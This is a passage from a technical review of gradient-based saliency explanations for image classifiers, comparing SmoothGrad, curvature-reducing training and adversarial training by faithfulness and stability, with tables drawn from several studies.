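The paper requires $C_1$ to be at most $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, but this is too loose. For $F = x^2$, with noise and perturbations drawn from the same normal distribution, $C_1$ is 4/7, or 0.57. This makes the right-hand side negative, which is impossible for a limit on a squared error. The formula makes sense only if $C_1$ is below 1/4, and it guarantees an improvement on the copies' average only if $C_2$ is also below $1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}$. If $C_1$ is 0.04, for example, $C_2$ must be below 0.6. For the ripple function, with noise and perturbations of width 0.1, both constants are below 0.001, so it easily meets these conditions.

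Yeh and colleagues illustrate the cancellation with a continuous function of two features, $a$ and $b$. Where $a$ is larger than $b$, the gradient is (1, 0) if the whole-number part of $a - b$ is even and (0, 1) if it is odd. At (20, 11.9), the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), so $b$ appears irrelevant. But raising $b$ to 15.9 raises the output to 18. Averaged over a very wide area, the gradient is about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts the rise of 2. For a tiny change in $b$, however, the plain gradient is accurate, because the output does not change.

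Yeh and colleagues averaged over 200 copies, with uniform noise of up to 0.2 in each pixel, and reported results for 50 images. They used large perturbations, replacing the image with a noisy black one for the plain gradient on MNIST and removing square patches for gradient times input. The last column gives the infidelity of an explanation they optimized for the same perturbations.

| Explanation and data | Maximum sensitivity, before and after smoothing | Infidelity, before and after smoothing | Optimized infidelity |
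|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, MNIST | 0.86, 0.23 | 4.12, 1.84 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input, MNIST | 0.56, 0.28 | 2.38, 1.89 | 0.46 |
| Gradient times input, CIFAR-10 | 1.15, 1.15 | 15.99, 13.94 | 2.27 |
| Gradient times input, ImageNet | 1.16, 0.59 | 0.25, 0.24 | 0.04 |

Smoothing more than halved the infidelity of the gradient on MNIST but reduced that of gradient times input on ImageNet only from 0.25 to 0.24. Yeh and colleagues say that smoothing improved both infidelity and sensitivity for every method and dataset, although the sensitivity printed in their table did not change on CIFAR-10. In every row of the table, the smoothed explanation remained far less accurate than the optimized one.

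They also rescaled every explanation to best fit the output changes before measuring infidelity. A gradient a thousand times too small would therefore get the same infidelity as one of the right size, so these results reflect the pattern of the attribution scores and not the shrinkage that saturation causes.

As the radius of the smoothing noise increased from 0.1 to 2.0 on MNIST, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose. Smoothing can therefore make an explanation both more stable and more accurate up to a point, after which further smoothing reduces accuracy even as stability improves.

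A small experiment with people suggests that the improvement may be too small to be useful. Yeh and colleagues trained one model to recognize birds and frogs from the picture and another to recognize them from a caption beside it. Sixteen participants used heatmaps to guess which half of the image each model relied on. They were right 47 percent of the time with the plain gradient, 50 percent with SmoothGrad and 88 percent with the optimized explanation. With 32 answers per method, the first two differ by one answer. Smoothing had lowered infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but participants still did no better than chance.

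### Which neighborhood to describe

The plain gradient is more faithful when the test makes tiny changes to the input, and a smoothed gradient is often more faithful when the changes are larger. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that this pattern is general. They describe eight methods, including the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, IG and LIME, as simple approximations of the network that differ only in the neighborhood they cover and in how they measure error. They prove that no method can be the best approximation in every neighborhood, and suggest choosing a method by its faithfulness in the neighborhood that matters.

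Even a test that compares explanations with gradients depends on whether it uses the gradient at the input or the gradients at noisy copies of it. The plain gradient matches the first exactly. SmoothGrad is the best single match for the second, because an average has the smallest mean squared distance to the vectors it averages. For the slope along $x_2$ in the ripple function at (0, 0), with noise of width 0.1, the mean squared distance to the slopes at the noisy copies is 50 for SmoothGrad and 150 for the plain gradient. SmoothGrad's 50 comes from variation among the copies, which no single map can represent.

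SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of a photograph that lie farther from the original than people probably imagine. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves a color image of 224 by 224 pixels a Euclidean distance of about 38.8, and nearly all the copies lie between 38.5 and 39.1 from the original. None are as close as the images in Ghorbani and colleagues' attacks, which moved by at most 12.2. The average therefore describes how the network treats visibly grainy pictures. The network may treat clean pictures similarly, but anyone drawing that conclusion should at least check that its predictions on the noisy copies agree with its prediction on the original.

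### SmoothGrad in removal tests

Myana and colleagues included SmoothGrad in their tests of ERIG, their method for steadier attributions along a path. They ran SmoothGrad with the usual settings of 10 percent noise and 50 copies, and ran the path methods for 200 steps from a black image. In the table, overlap is with the outline of the object, and higher is better for both measures.

| ImageNet model | Insertion, SmoothGrad | Insertion, IG | Overlap, SmoothGrad | Overlap, IG |
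|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.183 | 0.395 | 0.129 | 0.078 |
| EfficientNet | 0.252 | 0.359 | 0.101 | 0.064 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.077 | 0.169 | 0.136 | 0.083 |
| ViT-Base | 0.367 | 0.535 | 0.115 | 0.054 |
| EVA-02 | 0.385 | 0.561 | 0.104 | 0.053 |
| DeiT3 | 0.429 | 0.644 | 0.030 | 0.021 |

SmoothGrad's maps had the second-highest overlap with the object on five of the models, but the lowest insertion score of all six methods on every model, meaning they ranked pixels poorly for restoring the prediction. A plausible-looking map is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness here.

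Myana and colleagues did not test the plain gradient, so these scores do not show that smoothing made it less faithful. Bykov and colleagues did compare the two, and SmoothGrad scored slightly higher on faithfulness. Insertion measures contribution, which path methods are designed to explain, whereas SmoothGrad averages sensitivities. The low insertion scores are still a good reason not to use SmoothGrad alone to find the pixels that produced a prediction.

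Averaging did not always produce stable maps either. Myana and colleagues measured changes relative to the size of the attribution on ResNet-101, and SmoothGrad was the least stable of the six methods. It scored 102, compared with 30 for IG (lower is better). Fifty copies may have been too few, as they were for the ripple function.

### What a user has to state

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that an explanation of a single input conveys nothing definite about a complex model unless the developer also asserts that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. Otherwise, the model could do almost anything a short distance from that input. Anyone presenting a smoothed map should therefore state what question it is meant to address, which neighborhood it covers and how wide the noise was.

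The user's question determines which explanation is suitable. A user who asks which tiny change would alter the score needs the plain gradient. One who asks how the score responds to measurement errors needs smoothing with noise of the same size as those errors. One who asks what produced the score needs a baseline and a contribution method, which smoothing cannot replace. Tadesse and colleagues cite user studies in which people audited models better with faithful explanations but reasoned better about "what if" questions with stable ones.

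A noise width is ambiguous without a unit and a distribution. The radius of 0.2 that Yeh and colleagues use for uniform noise corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.115. Noise of that size moves an MNIST image a Euclidean distance of about 3.2 and a 224 by 224 color image about 45, so the same noise per pixel can produce neighborhoods of very different sizes.

Reporting how well the map fits the model within its neighborhood would also help. SmoothGrad's scores are the slopes of a linear fit, so a user can run the model on the noisy copies and calculate how much of the variation in output the fit explains. For the ripple function, noise of width 0.003 is enough to rank $x_1$ first, but the fit explains only 15 percent of the variation around (0, 0). With noise of width 0.1, it explains 99.5 percent.

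## Training networks whose gradients change slowly

SmoothGrad averages a network's gradients without changing the network. The alternative is to train a different network whose plain gradient already changes slowly. Its heatmap needs no smoothing and has no explanation gap, since it comes directly from the network that makes the predictions. But developers have to choose this kind of training before they deploy the network.

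### Smaller weights, softer units and a penalty on the Hessian

For a single softplus unit, $\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(w^\top x)$, the size of the Hessian is at most $\beta\|w\|^2/4$. It therefore depends on how sharply the unit bends and how large its weights are. In their 2020 work, Dombrowski and colleagues extend this limit to a fully connected network with $L$ layers. If $s_l$ is the size of layer $l$'s weight matrix, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, then

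$$\|H\|_F \le \frac{\beta}{4}\,\big(s_1 s_2 \cdots s_L\big)\sum_{m=1}^{L} s_1 s_2 \cdots s_m$$

The norm $\|H\|_F$ measures the Hessian in the same way. Halving $\beta$ halves the limit, and halving all the weights of a two-layer network reduces it to an eighth or less. This suggests training with weight decay, a common technique that pulls every weight towards zero, and using softplus units with a small $\beta$ for the predictions as well as the explanations.

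Softplus units alone do not guarantee that gradients change slowly, because large weights can undo the softening. A network with $\beta = 1$ can compute the same function as one with $\beta = 10$ if its first-layer weights and the constant terms of its hidden layers are ten times as large and its last-layer weights are one tenth as large. However, Dombrowski and colleagues found that networks trained with different values of $\beta$ ended up with similar weight norms, so training did not cancel the softening.

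A third option is to add $\zeta\|H\|_F^2$ at each training image to the training loss, where $\zeta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing this norm exactly would take one backward pass per input feature, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Computing $\|Hv\|^2$ for a random vector $v$ with independent standard normal entries takes only two backward passes, and its average over $v$ equals $\|H\|_F^2$. For example, if $H$ has 3 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, $\|Hv\|^2 = 9v_1^2 + 16v_2^2$, which averages 25.

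Dombrowski and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and added random noise to all 10,000 test images. The last column below gives the average correlation between the gradient maps before and after adding noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percent of the pixel range.

| Weight decay | Units | Hessian penalty $\zeta$ | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | ReLU | none | 85.8% | 0.32 |
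| 0.0005 | ReLU | none | 88.6% | 0.45 |
| 0.005 | ReLU | none | 86.1% | 0.62 |
| none | softplus, $\beta = 10$ | none | 85.6% | 0.34 |
| none | softplus, $\beta = 1$ | none | 85.6% | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | softplus, $\beta = 0.5$ | none | 72.0% | 0.89 |
| none | softplus, $\beta = 10$ | 0.00001 | 85.6% | 0.84 |
| none | softplus, $\beta = 10$ | 0.01 | 80.1% | 0.94 |

Moderate weight decay improved both accuracy and stability. The Hessian penalty gave the best trade-off, raising the correlation from 0.34 to 0.84 with almost no loss of accuracy. All three techniques lowered accuracy when applied strongly enough.

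In a network that combined all three techniques, the correlation also rose for other explanation methods, from 0.53 to 0.82 for IG and from 0.91 to 0.98 for layer-wise relevance propagation.

Dombrowski and colleagues present these techniques as defenses against manipulated explanations, but these tests used random noise. An optimizer that searches for the most damaging change to the input could distort the explanation much more. The limit on the Hessian applies to such attacks because it holds at every input, but the penalty acts only at the training images and so does not give the same assurance.

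### Networks built from layers with little bend

A Hessian penalty also has a loophole, because scaling down a network's outputs shrinks the Hessian without steadying the gradient's direction. Srinivas and colleagues avoid it by penalizing the ratio of Hessian to gradient introduced earlier, which they call normalized curvature:

$$\mathcal{C}_F(x) = \frac{\|H(x)\|}{\|\nabla F(x)\| + \varepsilon}$$

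The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If $\mathcal{C}_F$ is at most $C$ everywhere, a step $\delta$ changes the gradient, relative to its original length, by at most

$$\frac{\|\nabla F(x+\delta) - \nabla F(x)\|}{\|\nabla F(x)\|} \le C\|\delta\|\,e^{C\|\delta\|}$$

For short steps, this bound is roughly $C\|\delta\|$. The exponential factor accounts for the gradient growing during the step, as it does for the function $e^{Cx}$. With $C = 25$, a step of length 0.01 can change the gradient by at most 32 percent of its length. With $C = 271$, the bound for the same step is about 41 times the gradient's length, which is too loose to be useful.

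Low curvature also makes the gradient better at predicting the effects of small input changes. For a short step $\delta$, the error of the first-order approximation is at most about $C\|\delta\|^2/2$ times the gradient's length. The explanation of a low-curvature network can therefore be both steadier and more faithful, whereas smoothing an explanation map can make it steadier but less faithful.

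Computing $\mathcal{C}_F$ throughout training would be slow, so Srinivas and colleagues limit it layer by layer. For a chain of functions of one variable, $f = f_L \circ \dots \circ f_1$, the chain rule gives

$$\left|\frac{f''}{f'}\right| \le \sum_{i=1}^{L} \left|\frac{f_i''}{f_i'}\right| \prod_{j<i} |f_j'|$$

(The printed formula extends each product by one layer too many.) The bend of each layer counts in proportion to how much the earlier layers stretch their input. Their low-curvature networks restrict both:

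- The activation function is softplus minus $\log 2/\beta$. Its ratio of bend to slope never exceeds $\beta$, and as $\beta$ falls it approaches the straight line $z/2$, whereas ordinary softplus grows without limit. Each layer learns its own $\beta$, and a penalty pushes it down.
- Each convolutional or fully connected layer divides its weights by the most it could stretch any input, so it never stretches one by more than a factor of 1.
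- Batch normalization may stretch its input by up to a learned factor $\gamma$, which a penalty also keeps small. Fixing this factor at 1 made training diverge or fail.

Srinivas and colleagues compared these networks with several alternatives, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes. The gradient penalty in the table trains the network to have smaller gradients, and CURE is an earlier method that penalizes an estimate of the Hessian. The attack may change each image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.1.

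| Training | Normalized curvature | Gradient length | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 270.9 | 19.7 | 77.4% | 37.6% | 100 |
| Softplus and weight decay | 70.4 | 18.1 | 77.4% | 38.0% | 100 |
| Low-curvature layers | 69.5 | 22.0 | 77.3% | 39.7% | 160 |
| Gradient penalty | 89.5 | 8.9 | 77.2% | 61.1% | 270 |
| Low-curvature layers and gradient penalty | 25.3 | 9.9 | 77.3% | 63.4% | 350 |
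| CURE | 116.3 | 8.9 | 76.5% | 61.3% | 500 |
| Adversarial training | 63.8 | 8.0 | 77.0% | 64.7% | 500 |

Reducing curvature caused almost no loss of accuracy here. Softplus units with weight decay reduced curvature about as much as the special low-curvature layers did, without adding training time. Resistance to attack came mostly from smaller gradients, since the low-curvature layers alone raised accuracy under attack by only two percentage points.

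To test the gradients directly, Srinivas and colleagues added random noise with a length between 0.001 and 0.1 to images. The gradients of networks with both low-curvature layers and a gradient penalty changed about a tenth as much as those of standard networks. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the strongest noise changes each value by only about half a gray level. Ghorbani and colleagues' attacks could move an image of this size by 1.7, and even $C = 25$ gives no guarantee at that distance.

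The curvature figures may also overstate the benefit for heatmaps, because they are computed from the training loss rather than a logit. In a two-class linear classifier with logit difference $w^\top x$, the gradient never changes direction, yet the normalized curvature of the loss is $p\|w\|$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. Shrinking the weights lowers this curvature without making the heatmap any steadier. Part of the drop from 69.5 to 25.3 could come from this, since the gradient penalty more than halved the gradient's length.

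### Softplus networks on larger images

Mehrpanah and colleagues measured speckle instead of curvature. They trained a five-layer convolutional network on Imagenette with softplus units and $\beta = 0.9$. The expected frequency of its plain gradient maps was 0.202, compared with 0.390 for the ReLU version, and was well below what SmoothGrad achieved on the ReLU version. SmoothGrad lowered the softplus network's frequency only slightly, to 0.196. On average, speckle increased with $\beta$ across Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette at two image sizes, with ten random starts each.

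Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training the Imagenette networks once they reached 60 percent accuracy on validation images, because ReLU networks usually learn faster and they wanted to compare networks of similar ability. This cap concealed the lower accuracy of the smoother networks, which appeared when they removed it and trained for about 200 epochs. The link between $\beta$ and speckle also became less clear.

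Srinivas and colleagues' softplus network lost no accuracy, possibly because it was a ResNet-18, which has skip connections and batch normalization. Mehrpanah and colleagues left both out of their main experiments to isolate the effect of ReLU. When they added batch normalization in a separate test, the gradient maps became considerably more speckled. In a vision transformer, the smooth activation GELU gave slightly more speckle than ReLU (0.248 against 0.239), so what works for small convolutional networks may not work for transformers.

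### Adversarial training

Adversarial training doesn't mention gradients or curvature. It asks the network to give the correct answer throughout a small neighborhood of each training image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights, $y$ the correct label and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. Each training step uses an attack to search for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most without altering any pixel value by more than $\epsilon$, then updates the weights using the changed image. Paiton and colleagues showed only that this training flattens decision boundaries.

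Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, tested the heatmaps themselves. On each of three datasets, they trained one version of a network normally, one adversarially, and one adversarially with a smoothing block inside the network. Each cell below gives the results for the three versions in that order.

| Measure | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
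| Accuracy (%) | 89.9, 79.9, 80.3 | 90.9, 80.5, 80.8 | 96.3, 70.8, 66.6 |
| Accuracy under attack (%) | 9.5, 67.7, 66.8 | 4.8, 54.3, 53.9 | 1.6, 12.2, 13.5 |
| Sparsity, gradient | 0.54, 0.74, 0.73 | 0.49, 0.68, 0.67 | 0.51, 0.53, 0.54 |
| Relative output stability, gradient (lower is better) | 11.03, 13.12, 11.77 | 2.33, 2.55, 2.54 | 2.74, 2.88, 2.77 |
| Relative output stability, IG (lower is better) | 7.26, 9.19, 8.56 | 4.25, 4.48, 4.36 | 5.56, 5.60, 5.57 |

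Adversarial training lowered accuracy by at least ten points on every dataset, far more than in Srinivas and colleagues' experiment, probably because the attacks were stronger. On CIFAR-10, Bhusal and colleagues allowed every pixel value to change by a tenth of its range, which can move an image by a distance of 5.5, compared with 0.1 for Srinivas and colleagues.

In return, the maps became sparser. The sparsity measure is 0 if all pixels have scores of equal size and close to 1 if only one pixel has a nonzero score. The maps also changed less when Bhusal and colleagues added noise that didn't change the predicted label.

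Relative output stability, however, got worse on all three datasets. It compares the change in the map $\Phi$ with the change in the list of logits $z$, and takes the worst case among nearby inputs $x'$ with the same predicted label:

$$\max_{x'}\; \frac{\big\|\big(\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\big)/\Phi(x)\big\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can make explanations fluctuate even when the logits barely move. The formula divides the change in the map by the change in the logits, so a higher score shows only that the map changes more relative to the logits. If a step changes a normal network's map by 40 percent and its logits by 2, the score is 0.2. If the same step changes an adversarially trained network's map by 10 percent and its logits by 0.25, the score is 0.4. The second network looks half as stable, although its map changed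 only a quarter as much.

Sparse maps are at a further disadvantage because they have many scores near zero. The division in the numerator applies to each pixel separately, so a tiny change to one of these scores counts heavily.

### Blurring inside the network

The smoothing block works on feature maps, the grids of activations that a convolutional layer produces. If $A$ is a set of feature maps, the block replaces it with

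$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(G_\sigma(A)\big)$$

$G_\sigma$ blurs each map slightly, using a 3 by 3 window. The $1\times1$ convolution mixes the blurred maps using learned weights, and the block adds the result to the original maps. This encourages smoothness but does not enforce it, because training could set the learned weights to zero and leave the original maps unchanged.

The block improved relative output stability on every dataset compared with adversarial training alone, but never to the level of the normally trained network. (A second table in the paper gives 4.16 instead of 4.36 for IG on CIFAR-10, which would be better than normal training.) Placing the block deeper in the network helped slightly less.

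Some of these differences may be chance variation between training runs. Bhusal and colleagues' formula for the width of the blur gives a standard deviation of about 5 pixels for a 32-pixel image. Within a 3 by 3 window, a Gaussian that wide weights all nine positions almost equally, so it is nearly a plain average. Yet when they tested a plain average separately on Imagenette, the gradient's stability score was 2.52, compared with 2.77 for the Gaussian. That gap is larger than the rise from 2.74 to 2.88 that they attribute to adversarial training. The rise on Fashion-MNIST, from 11.03 to 13.12, is harder to attribute to chance, because the two filters differed there by only 0.39.

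Bhusal and colleagues also say that the block preserves faithfulness, based on a test that removes the highest-ranked pixels and fills the gaps with estimates from neighboring pixels.

| Dataset and method | Normal | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, gradient | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Fashion-MNIST, IG | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
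| CIFAR-10, IG | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Imagenette, gradient | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Imagenette, IG | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Compared with adversarial training alone, the block raised the gradient's score on all three datasets but lowered IG's on two. But the test scores the maps being compared on different networks. If one network's output drops faster whichever pixels are removed, its maps score higher even if they rank the pixels no better. Measuring each network's output as pixels are removed in random order would show how much this affects the scores.

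### What 65 participants preferred

Bhusal and colleagues showed gradient maps from the three kinds of network to 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. Each student rated 60 maps from 1 to 5 without knowing which network each one came from.

| Rating | Normal | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation gives enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
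| I trust the model's classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

When participants compared the three maps side by side, 58 percent found the smoothed one easiest to understand, 27 percent chose the adversarial one and 15 percent chose the normal one. Participants often called the normal network's maps too noisy and said the smoothed ones matched the object better.

These ratings measure plausibility, because the task gave participants no way to check whether a map described its network accurately. A cleaner map could earn more trust even if it was less accurate. On each of the two datasets, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the network that participants trusted most made about twice as many errors as the one they trusted least. Yeh and colleagues' much smaller study instead asked questions that had right and wrong answers.

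### Smooth networks can still saturate

The earlier example of saturation, $1 - e^{-5x}$, has no kinks and a normalized curvature of 5 everywhere, yet its gradient falls from 5 to 0.034 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. If normalized curvature is at most $C$, the gradient can shrink by a factor of at most $e^{Cr}$ over a distance $r$. In this example that factor is 148, which matches the actual drop. But a uniform mid-gray CIFAR-10 image lies about 28 units from a black one, so even a network with $C = 25$ could lose almost all of its gradient between the two.

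Some of these training methods might even widen the plateaus. A gradient penalty and adversarial training both train the network to keep its output nearly constant around each training image. The output must still differ between classes, so more of its rise must happen farther from the images. The gradient at an image would then be steady but reveal little about how the score became high. The experiments above compare gradients at neighboring inputs, which cannot show whether this happens.

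Finding out what produced a score still requires a contribution method, as it does with smoothed maps. Slowly changing gradients make IG's sum more accurate for a given number of points, but they don't determine which baseline or path to use.

### Explaining a replacement

Suppose a bank uses a ReLU network to refuse a loan, then trains a smoother network to explain the refusal. The smoother network's heatmap may faithfully describe how that network would treat the applicant, but it explains the bank's decision only if both networks rely on the same features.

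The difference in accuracy between two networks is the minimum rate at which their predictions differ. On Imagenette, the normal network was right on 96.3 percent of images and the smoothed adversarial one on 66.6 percent, so their predictions must differ on at least 29.7 percent. Two equally accurate networks can still disagree, since they can be wrong about different images. Two models can also reach the same prediction in different ways, as Bordt and colleagues found when SHAP explained two models differently on an input where they agreed.

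Such training therefore suits people who have not yet deployed a model and can deploy the smoother network. An explanation of decisions that an existing network has already made has to come from that network, even where its gradients change abruptly or are close to zero.
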